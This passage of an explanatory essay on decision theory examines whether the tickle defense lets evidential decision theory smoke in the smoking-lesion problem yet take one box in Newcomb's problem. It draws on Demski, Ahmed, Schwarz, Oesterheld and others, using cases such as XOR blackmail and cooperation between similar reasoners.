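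Knowledge of the policy covers cases that Eells's metatickle does not. In Neal's story, the common cause affects which decision rule people follow. If the rule shows up in the agent's policy, she has already taken it into account. She also does not need to know how strong her desire is, as long as she knows how likely she is to smoke. Even Demski's robots would know their type, because a robot that knew it smoked at 1.5 times the exploration rate would know that it was a smoke-lover. It would then prefer to smoke.

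The same reasoning makes an EDT agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can work out the agent's policy but not the action the agent randomly draws from it. An agent that knows its policy is to take one box 99% of the time is certain that the opaque box contains the million. It then does better by $1,000 if it takes both boxes, so the policy is unstable. An agent that knows its policy is to take both boxes is certain that the opaque box is empty, and still prefers to take both. Only this second policy is stable, although it yields just $1,000.

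Demski also proposed a rule for which causes CDT should recognize, the "Law of Logical Causality". If learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to her own act, she must treat that event as an effect of the act. A perfect predictor's forecast would count as an effect, so CDT would take one box. The lesion would remain a cause, because an agent who knows her policy would not change her estimate of how likely she is to smoke if she learned she had the lesion.

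### The theorem and its proof

Demski turned the argument into a theorem with four assumptions. He gives an EDT agent and a CDT agent the same Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities describing each connection. D stands for the agent's mixed strategy and A for the resulting act.

1. Each agent gives more than the minimum probability only to acts with the highest expected utility, which the EDT agent calculates evidentially and the CDT agent causally.
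2. Each act has at least a small probability epsilon.
3. The agent knows D when it evaluates its acts.
4. Only D directly influences A. Anything else that is correlated with the random draw must be an effect of the act.

It follows that exactly the same mixed strategies are stable for both agents.

The proof is short. To evaluate an act, CDT removes the arrows leading into A and then supposes that the agent performs the act. EDT supposes the same thing without removing the arrows. The two calculations can differ only if the act is evidence about its causes. But D is the only direct cause of A, and the agent already knows it. For any state S that the act does not affect,

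P(S | A, D) = P(S | D).

D therefore screens off the act from everything that came before it, and both theories assign the same expected utility to every act. The other assumptions are the same for both agents, so the agents have the same stable strategies.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agents will choose the same strategy when several are stable. It also assumes that they already know their strategy when they compare acts. If they compared whole strategies instead, the choice of strategy could be evidence about a predictor or a lesion, and the theories could disagree again. Demski rejects that approach because an agent who is certain of its strategy has no well-defined probabilities conditional on having a different one. An evidentialist could reply that the agent should compare strategies before it becomes certain of its own.

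Knowing one's policy in advance is a demanding requirement, but Demski argues that agents can learn it from experience. He studied an EDT agent that uses *logical induction*, which learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what the agent's own program will do. The agent faces a long series of Newcomb problems in which the predictor uses the same probabilities as the agent. Each time, the agent receives 10 times the probability it gave to taking one box, minus 1 if it does take one. It eventually learns that its choice doesn't affect the first amount, so taking one box only lowers its payoff by 1. From then on it takes both boxes, except when exploring.

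Demski describes his proofs as versions of the tickle defense, and notes that philosophers already knew that evidential and causal decision theory agree for agents with ideal introspection. Demski's agents don't get stuck where Skyrms's deliberator did, because they are uncertain only about a random draw. The theorem describes stable strategies, but not how an agent reaches one.

### Predictors and slips

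A predictor that can foresee the random draw violates the fourth assumption unless its forecast counts as an effect of the act. If such a predictor is always right in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that knows its policy still finds the million whenever it takes one box and never when it takes both, so it takes one. Under the usual causal assumptions, a CDT agent takes both. EDT and CDT still disagree about Death in Damascus, too, if Death can foresee the draw.

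Demski calls these the most extreme cases, but the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it sees the draw one time in a hundred and otherwise goes by the agent's policy, the act changes the probability of the million by 0.01, which is worth $10,000. The second box adds only $1,000, so EDT still takes one box.

The lesion itself can also violate the fourth assumption if it works like a trembling hand, causing slips of the kind van Fraassen described. Suppose that an agent resolves to abstain, and that people with this resolution smoke by accident 3% of the time if they have the lesion and 1% of the time if they don't. If half of them have it, then

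P(lesion | smoke) = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75

P(lesion | abstain) = 97/(97 + 99) = 0.495.

The residual correlation is about 0.26, well above the limit of 0.10, so under EDT she should keep to her resolution. The slips are rare, but they account for every smoker among people with her policy, so they determine what she could infer from smoking.

The Law of Logical Causality doesn't help here. Learning that she has the lesion would raise her probability of smoking from 2% to 3%, so under the law she would have to treat the lesion as an effect of smoking. Demski accepts that it might count as an effect in such a case. The two theories would then agree, but both would imply that she should abstain, even though smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

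### Blackmail by a good predictor

Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", or recommending acts for what they reveal as well as what they cause. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree but argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because some rival theories also recommend taking one box. A different case is harder for evidentialists to accept.

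In *Exploiting EDT*, Fallenstein (2014) doubted that the smoking lesion was a good argument against EDT, because an AI system would know its own utility function and could take it into account. Fallenstein and a colleague therefore devised a problem that this kind of self-knowledge does not solve. An EDT agent invests in the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is extremely good at predicting the agent finds out whether there is a scandal and whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher e-mails the agent, explaining the scheme and asking for the money, only if there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both. The problem was later named *XOR blackmail* after this "exclusive or" condition.

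Once the e-mail arrives, paying means there is no scandal, and refusing means there is one. An EDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. But paying only affects in which cases the e-mail arrives, not whether there is a scandal, as the results for a perfect predictor show.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Gets the e-mail, pays $100 million | No e-mail, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
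| Agent who would refuse | No e-mail, loses nothing | Gets the e-mail, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

In the comments, Demski pointed out that an agent who knew of the scheme beforehand would block the researcher's messages. Such an agent isn't happy to pay for good news, although blocking the messages is also a way of managing the news. Fallenstein agreed, and compared the agent to a CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction is made, the CDT agent would gladly pay for a potion that made it unable to lift more than one box.

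Demski also considered a tickle defense. If the agent knows that it is the kind that pays, this knowledge screens off its act from the researcher's prediction. Refusing would then make a scandal no more likely, so the agent should refuse, which contradicts the assumption that it pays. He found this reply implausible because an agent that imagines refusing would more naturally conclude that the researcher had foreseen the refusal and that there was a scandal. He added that some agents cannot have the required self-knowledge, because they follow a "chicken rule" of doing something else whenever they can prove what they will do. Such an agent can't predict that it will pay, but it knows that the researcher's prediction is correct, so it pays.

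Demski's later work on policies clarifies when the defense succeeds. Suppose the researcher can predict the agent's policy but not its random draw. If the agent knows its policy is to pay, it can infer from the e-mail that there is no scandal, and it would rather keep its money. If it knows its policy is to refuse, it can infer that there is a scandal, and paying would only add to its loss. So refusing is the only stable policy. But if the researcher also foresees the draw, the act remains evidence about the scandal, and an EDT agent pays even though it knows its policy.

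The theorem does not cover this last case, because the fourth assumption allows only effects of the act to be correlated with the draw, and the e-mail depends on the draw but arrives before the act. Demski had expected to be comfortable excluding such cases. In *CDT=EDT?*, his summary of the whole series, he recalled that he had come to reject every argument that once seemed to him to favor CDT. He suspected that an EDT agent could discover by experiment any causal relationship worth using.

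XOR blackmail changed Demski's mind. An agent that experimented after receiving the e-mail would find no scandal each time it paid and a scandal each time it refused. These results would suggest that paying prevents scandals, though it seems clear that it does not. After a discussion with Fallenstein, Demski added a note to the theorem saying he was much less optimistic about its general argument. He still did not know where the other notion of causality, in which paying has no effect on scandals, came from or whether to trust it.

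## Whether an evidential agent can smoke and still take one box

### The million at stake

The tickle defense may also lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she can already tell from her inclinations whether the million is in the opaque box, her choice is no further evidence of it, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does for Demski's agents who know their policy.

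crazy88 and a co-author (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, present this as a dilemma. If the defense fails, EDT "loses" in medical cases like the smoking lesion. If it succeeds, EDT joins CDT in losing Newcomb's problem.

Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to agree with CDT, so they did not regard two-boxing as a loss. Huttegger has the same aim. But many people are drawn to EDT because one-boxers get rich. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, denies that this vindicates EDT, because evidential agents' success does not generalize to other problems. Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that philosophers who welcome two-boxing are fitting the theory to their intuitions. He preferred to look for an agent who reliably gets rich and then ask whether her reasoning makes sense.

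An evidential agent can justify both smoking and taking one box only if self-knowledge removes the correlation between smoking and the lesion but leaves enough correlation between the agent's choice of boxes and the prediction to favor taking one box.

### What the lesion affects and what the predictor foresees

Arif Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, argues that rational choice depends only on what an act is evidence of, and that causal knowledge has no separate role. For each apparent counterexample he considers, Ahmed tries to show that EDT's advice is the same as CDT's or better.

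He counts the smoking lesion among the cases where the advice is the same. Like Eells, he relies on the agent knowing the states through which the lesion works, which he calls her "current predecision desires and beliefs".

The word "predecision" distinguishes the lesion from a good predictor. In 2018, Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld listed three things through which a cause could influence a rational agent's act: her beliefs, her desires and her decision algorithm, the procedure that turns beliefs and desires into a choice. They held that an EDT agent knows enough about her beliefs and desires to remove any correlation that runs through them. This knowledge may not remove a correlation that runs through her algorithm, because she may know everything that goes into her reasoning without yet knowing what she will decide. A good predictor forecasts that decision.

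*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Wolfgang Schwarz's commentary on Ahmed's book, gives a concrete example of this. A woman has swallowed a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. A man shows her $10 in a transparent box and offers her either an opaque box alone or both boxes, with the money going to her favorite charity. He says that she faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he has put $1,000 in the opaque box only if she took that box alone yesterday. She has often seen him make the offer to other people and foresee what they would do.

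Schwarz thinks many people in the agent's position would be more than 80% confident that the man was telling the truth. Suppose she is 80% confident, and that if the story is true, her two choices match three times out of four, whichever she makes today. If the story is false, her choice is no evidence about the box. The residual correlation is then 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4, which is worth $400 to the charity, compared with $10 for taking both boxes.

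Here the agent can know her beliefs and desires perfectly, and her choice today will still be correlated with her choice yesterday. She had the same beliefs and desires yesterday, so learning what they lead her to choose today is evidence of what they led her to choose then. The correlation would disappear if she already knew her exact probability of taking one box and a separate random draw determined her choice each day. Demski's agents take both boxes in that situation.

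Ahmed also has an argument that does not require the agent to know her desires, which Schwarz reconstructs as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that smoking is worse news than abstaining, that the agent knows this, and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. By abstaining, she then learns only that she avoids acts that would be bad news. This suggests that she follows EDT, but it is no evidence about whether she has the lesion. So smoking is not worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the assumption.

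The same argument fails in Newcomb's problem. An agent who takes one box because two-boxing would be bad news also learns that she follows EDT, which is the sort of fact a good predictor would have used. So her choice is still evidence that the million is there. This seems to be the evidentialist's best answer to the dilemma, because it does not depend on how well the agent can observe her cravings.

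Schwarz is not sure he follows Ahmed's reasoning, and he gives a case it does not cover. People with the lesion want to smoke so much that they prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it. The agent has only a mild desire to smoke, but she doesn't know this. Everyone with the lesion smokes, so abstaining would show that she does not have it, and EDT tells her to abstain. Ahmed's argument does not apply because she does not know whether smoking is bad news by her own preferences.

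The case resembles Demski's robots, which also act on desires they cannot detect. Schwarz thinks the case is coherent, though he is "not fully convinced", and he argues that a coherent case can count against EDT even if it is unrealistic. But this one is hard to imagine, because an overwhelming craving is the easiest kind to notice, and someone without one would ordinarily notice that too.

Another of Schwarz's objections limits how the evidentialist can state her answer. Ahmed suggests that an agent who doesn't know she wants to smoke will discover it as she deliberates. Schwarz replies that smoking is still bad news until she has made up her mind, by which point she has nothing left to decide. Skyrms's model has a similar problem.

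The agent doesn't yet know what she will conclude in either the smoking case or Newcomb's problem, so this uncertainty alone can't justify treating them differently. The difference must be in what her conclusion would be evidence of. If the lesion influenced what people concluded from their reasoning, it would be like the predictor, and an evidentialist who takes one box should also abstain from smoking.

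Cases where an agent chooses one act but does another are easier to handle. Ahmed answers van Fraassen by having EDT evaluate *trying* to smoke instead of smoking, and Schwarz agrees. The evidentialist still gets the million when her options are described this way, since a predictor who foresees what she will try to do is just as useful to her.

### How much correlation each choice can bear

Even if self-knowledge weakens both correlations equally, EDT may still recommend smoking and taking one box, because the stakes differ. If r is the residual correlation, smoking is better than abstaining by 10 − 100r, and taking one box is better than taking both by $1,000,000r − $1,000. An EDT agent therefore smokes if r is below 0.1 and takes one box if r is above 0.001.

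| Residual correlation in both problems | Advantage of smoking | Advantage of one box | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −$1,000 | Smoke, take both |
| 0.0005 | +9.95 | −$500 | Smoke, take both |
| 0.05 | +5 | +$49,000 | Smoke, take one |
| 0.2 | −10 | +$199,000 | Abstain, take one |

An agent with imperfect self-knowledge can smoke and still take one box, but an agent who has completely removed the correlation cannot. The dilemma assumes that introspection either works or fails, but many real agents would be somewhere in between.

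This solution depends heavily on the payoffs. The example generously treats the pleasure of smoking as worth a tenth as much as avoiding cancer. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the limit for smoking is also 0.001, so no single value of r makes both smoking and one-boxing better. An evidentialist could then smoke and one-box only if the correlations differed between the two problems, as Ahmed's argument implies they do.

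### Betting in the waiting room

In *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* (2017), Oesterheld raises the possibility that some apparent counterexamples to EDT use probabilities that nobody in the situation would believe. For example, critics have said that EDT tells us to avoid doctors, because people who go to the doctor are more likely to be ill than people who stay at home. Oesterheld thinks that in any realistic version this correlation disappears once we account for what we already know, and he endorses Ahmed's form of the tickle defense. But he also asks what happens if we insist that some correlation remains.

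Someone might accept that correlation, go to the doctor anyway, and be offered a bet in the waiting room on whether she is ill. If she believes the stated probabilities, she should think illness more likely than she would have if she had stayed at home, and bet accordingly. Oesterheld suspects that many people wouldn't. They may be stating probabilities for people who never thought about decision theory, while sensing that the correlation doesn't apply to their own choice.

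To apply the test to the smoking lesion, suppose a ticket pays $100 if its owner has the lesion. On the original figures, the agent should value it at $82 after deciding to smoke, but at $18 after deciding to abstain. If she would value it equally in both cases, the residual correlation is zero for her, and under EDT she should smoke. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the opaque box should be worth $900,000 to someone who has just chosen it alone, and $100,000 to someone who has just chosen both.

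Oesterheld's suggestion is a guess about people's intuitions, and the post reports no experiment. The suggestion also does not refute CDT. A two-boxer can accept both prices for the opaque box and still say that her choice did not affect its contents, which is how Oesterheld himself used to understand the theory. One commenter accepted the test but concluded that most people should smoke and take both boxes, because he thought they would not really change their minds about the million after choosing.

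Oesterheld's hypothesis would explain why people seem more willing to follow EDT when no tickle could remove the correlation. One of his examples is Ahmed's "Betting on the Past", which assumes that earlier events determine what we do. Alice chooses between two bets on whether past events cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if they do and loses $1 if they don't. Bet 2 wins $1 if they do and loses $10 if they don't.

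Bet 1 is better by $9 whether the statement is true or false, and Alice cannot affect the past, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, the statement is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, it is true and she wins $1. This link holds however well she knows her own desires, because it follows from the statement on the slip. The example would therefore still support EDT even if the tickle defense cost evidentialists the million in Newcomb's problem.

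### Evidentialists who would abstain

Some evidentialists reject the tickle defense. The essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* objects that the defense "changes the game" by replacing a gene that causes a choice with a gene that causes an urge. Its example is Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, in which a gene makes people chew gum and also causes fatal throat abscesses, although chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses.

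According to the essay, whether an evidential agent should chew gum depends on how much the people in the original study knew. If they had never heard of the link between the gene and gum, the correlation is no evidence about someone who refuses gum because of that link. Her refusal would be as pointless as giving a hospital the wrong address so that bad test results can't reach her. But if they knew everything she knows and the correlation appeared anyway, she should expect it to apply to her and not chew gum.

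The essay then applies this to "Newcomb's Soda", another of Yudkowsky's problems. Participants in a trial drink one of two sodas without knowing which. The first creates a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second creates one for vanilla. Anyone who drank the first soda will get $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. If 90% of the people who drank each soda choose the flavor it makes them desire, chocolate ice cream has an evidential value of $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, the same figures as for one-boxing and two-boxing with a 90% accurate predictor. The essay recommends chocolate, provided that the other participants also knew the rules.

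A commenter objected, much as Demski did about the lesion, that participants who followed EDT or CDT would not produce the correlation. The author replied that the soda might influence which decision theory participants found convincing. That answer is consistent, but the soda would then affect people's reasoning, which makes it much more like Newcomb's predictor than like a lesion that causes a craving.

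The essay's point about earlier participants helps explain why the usual statement of the smoking lesion is misleading. Statistics about people who smoked without knowing of the lesion are weak evidence about an agent who knows of it and decides on that basis. If informed and reflective people still showed the correlation, it would be less obvious that she should smoke. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein challenges that judgment with his "Coin Flip Creation" problem, which is structurally similar to the smoking lesion. He believes that the winning choice in it is to take one box, and he expects that some people who usually two-box will agree.

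### Cooperation between similar reasoners

The correlations that evidentialists most want to keep are often between people. In Ahmed's example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 in front of them, and each will receive $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000 alone. Alice cannot influence Bob, so she should take the money according to CDT. According to EDT, she should leave it if her choice is evidence of his. Her payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, so the threshold is again a 50.05% chance that their choices match.

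The tickle defense also applies to a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob if they are alike only in their beliefs and desires. Once Alice knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about Bob's act. But they may also be alike in how they reason or in how they carry out their decisions, and Ahmed thinks Alice could realistically believe this. He regards such prisoner's dilemmas as realistic cases where EDT and CDT recommend different acts, and he argues that EDT's recommendation to cooperate is correct.

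Oesterheld has extended the idea to agents who can never meet, in a proposal called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. A big enough universe probably contains many distant agents who reason much as we do but have different values. If one of them decides to give some weight to the others' values, her decision is evidence that others are doing the same, and all of them may be better off.

Suppose an agent loses 10 units of value by helping, and each of a million distant agents who helps adds 0.01 units to what she cares about. If all of them helped, she would gain 10,000. Under EDT, helping is worthwhile if her choice raises the probability that each of them helps by more than 10/10,000, or 0.001. With a billion such agents, the threshold is 0.000001. A very weak correlation could therefore be enough, but if self-knowledge removes the correlation entirely, helping isn't worthwhile however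 many distant agents there are. Oesterheld's proposal needs correlations that remain after introspection, even though he uses introspection to dismiss the case of the doctor.

In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) finds a conflict between the intuitions behind these two positions. He feels strongly that one should smoke in the lesion problem, apparently because decisions should not be about managing the news. He also feels strongly that one should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of oneself, because the copy is logically guaranteed to make the same choice. But he says that cooperating for that reason also sounds like managing the news.

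DiGiovanni does not discuss the tickle defense, which offers a way to both smoke and take one box. On the evidentialist's account, a self-aware agent may smoke because her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, though it is still evidence about her copy. An evidentialist who argues this way can't also say that managing the news, or choosing an act for the good news it would bring, is wrong in itself. If smoking were still correlated with the lesion for such an agent, and strongly enough to matter, she would have to abstain.

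DiGiovanni mainly argues that a strong feeling about what to do in a particular case is not itself a reason to do it, and that we should judge the underlying reasons on their own merits. He also rejects choosing a decision theory by asking which one performs best, since the theories disagree about what performing better means. On his view, neither the wish to smoke nor the wish for the million could justify the tickle defense. An evidentialist would have to show independently that lesions work through desires she can notice, and that predictors and distant reasoners share something with her that she cannot learn before she decides.
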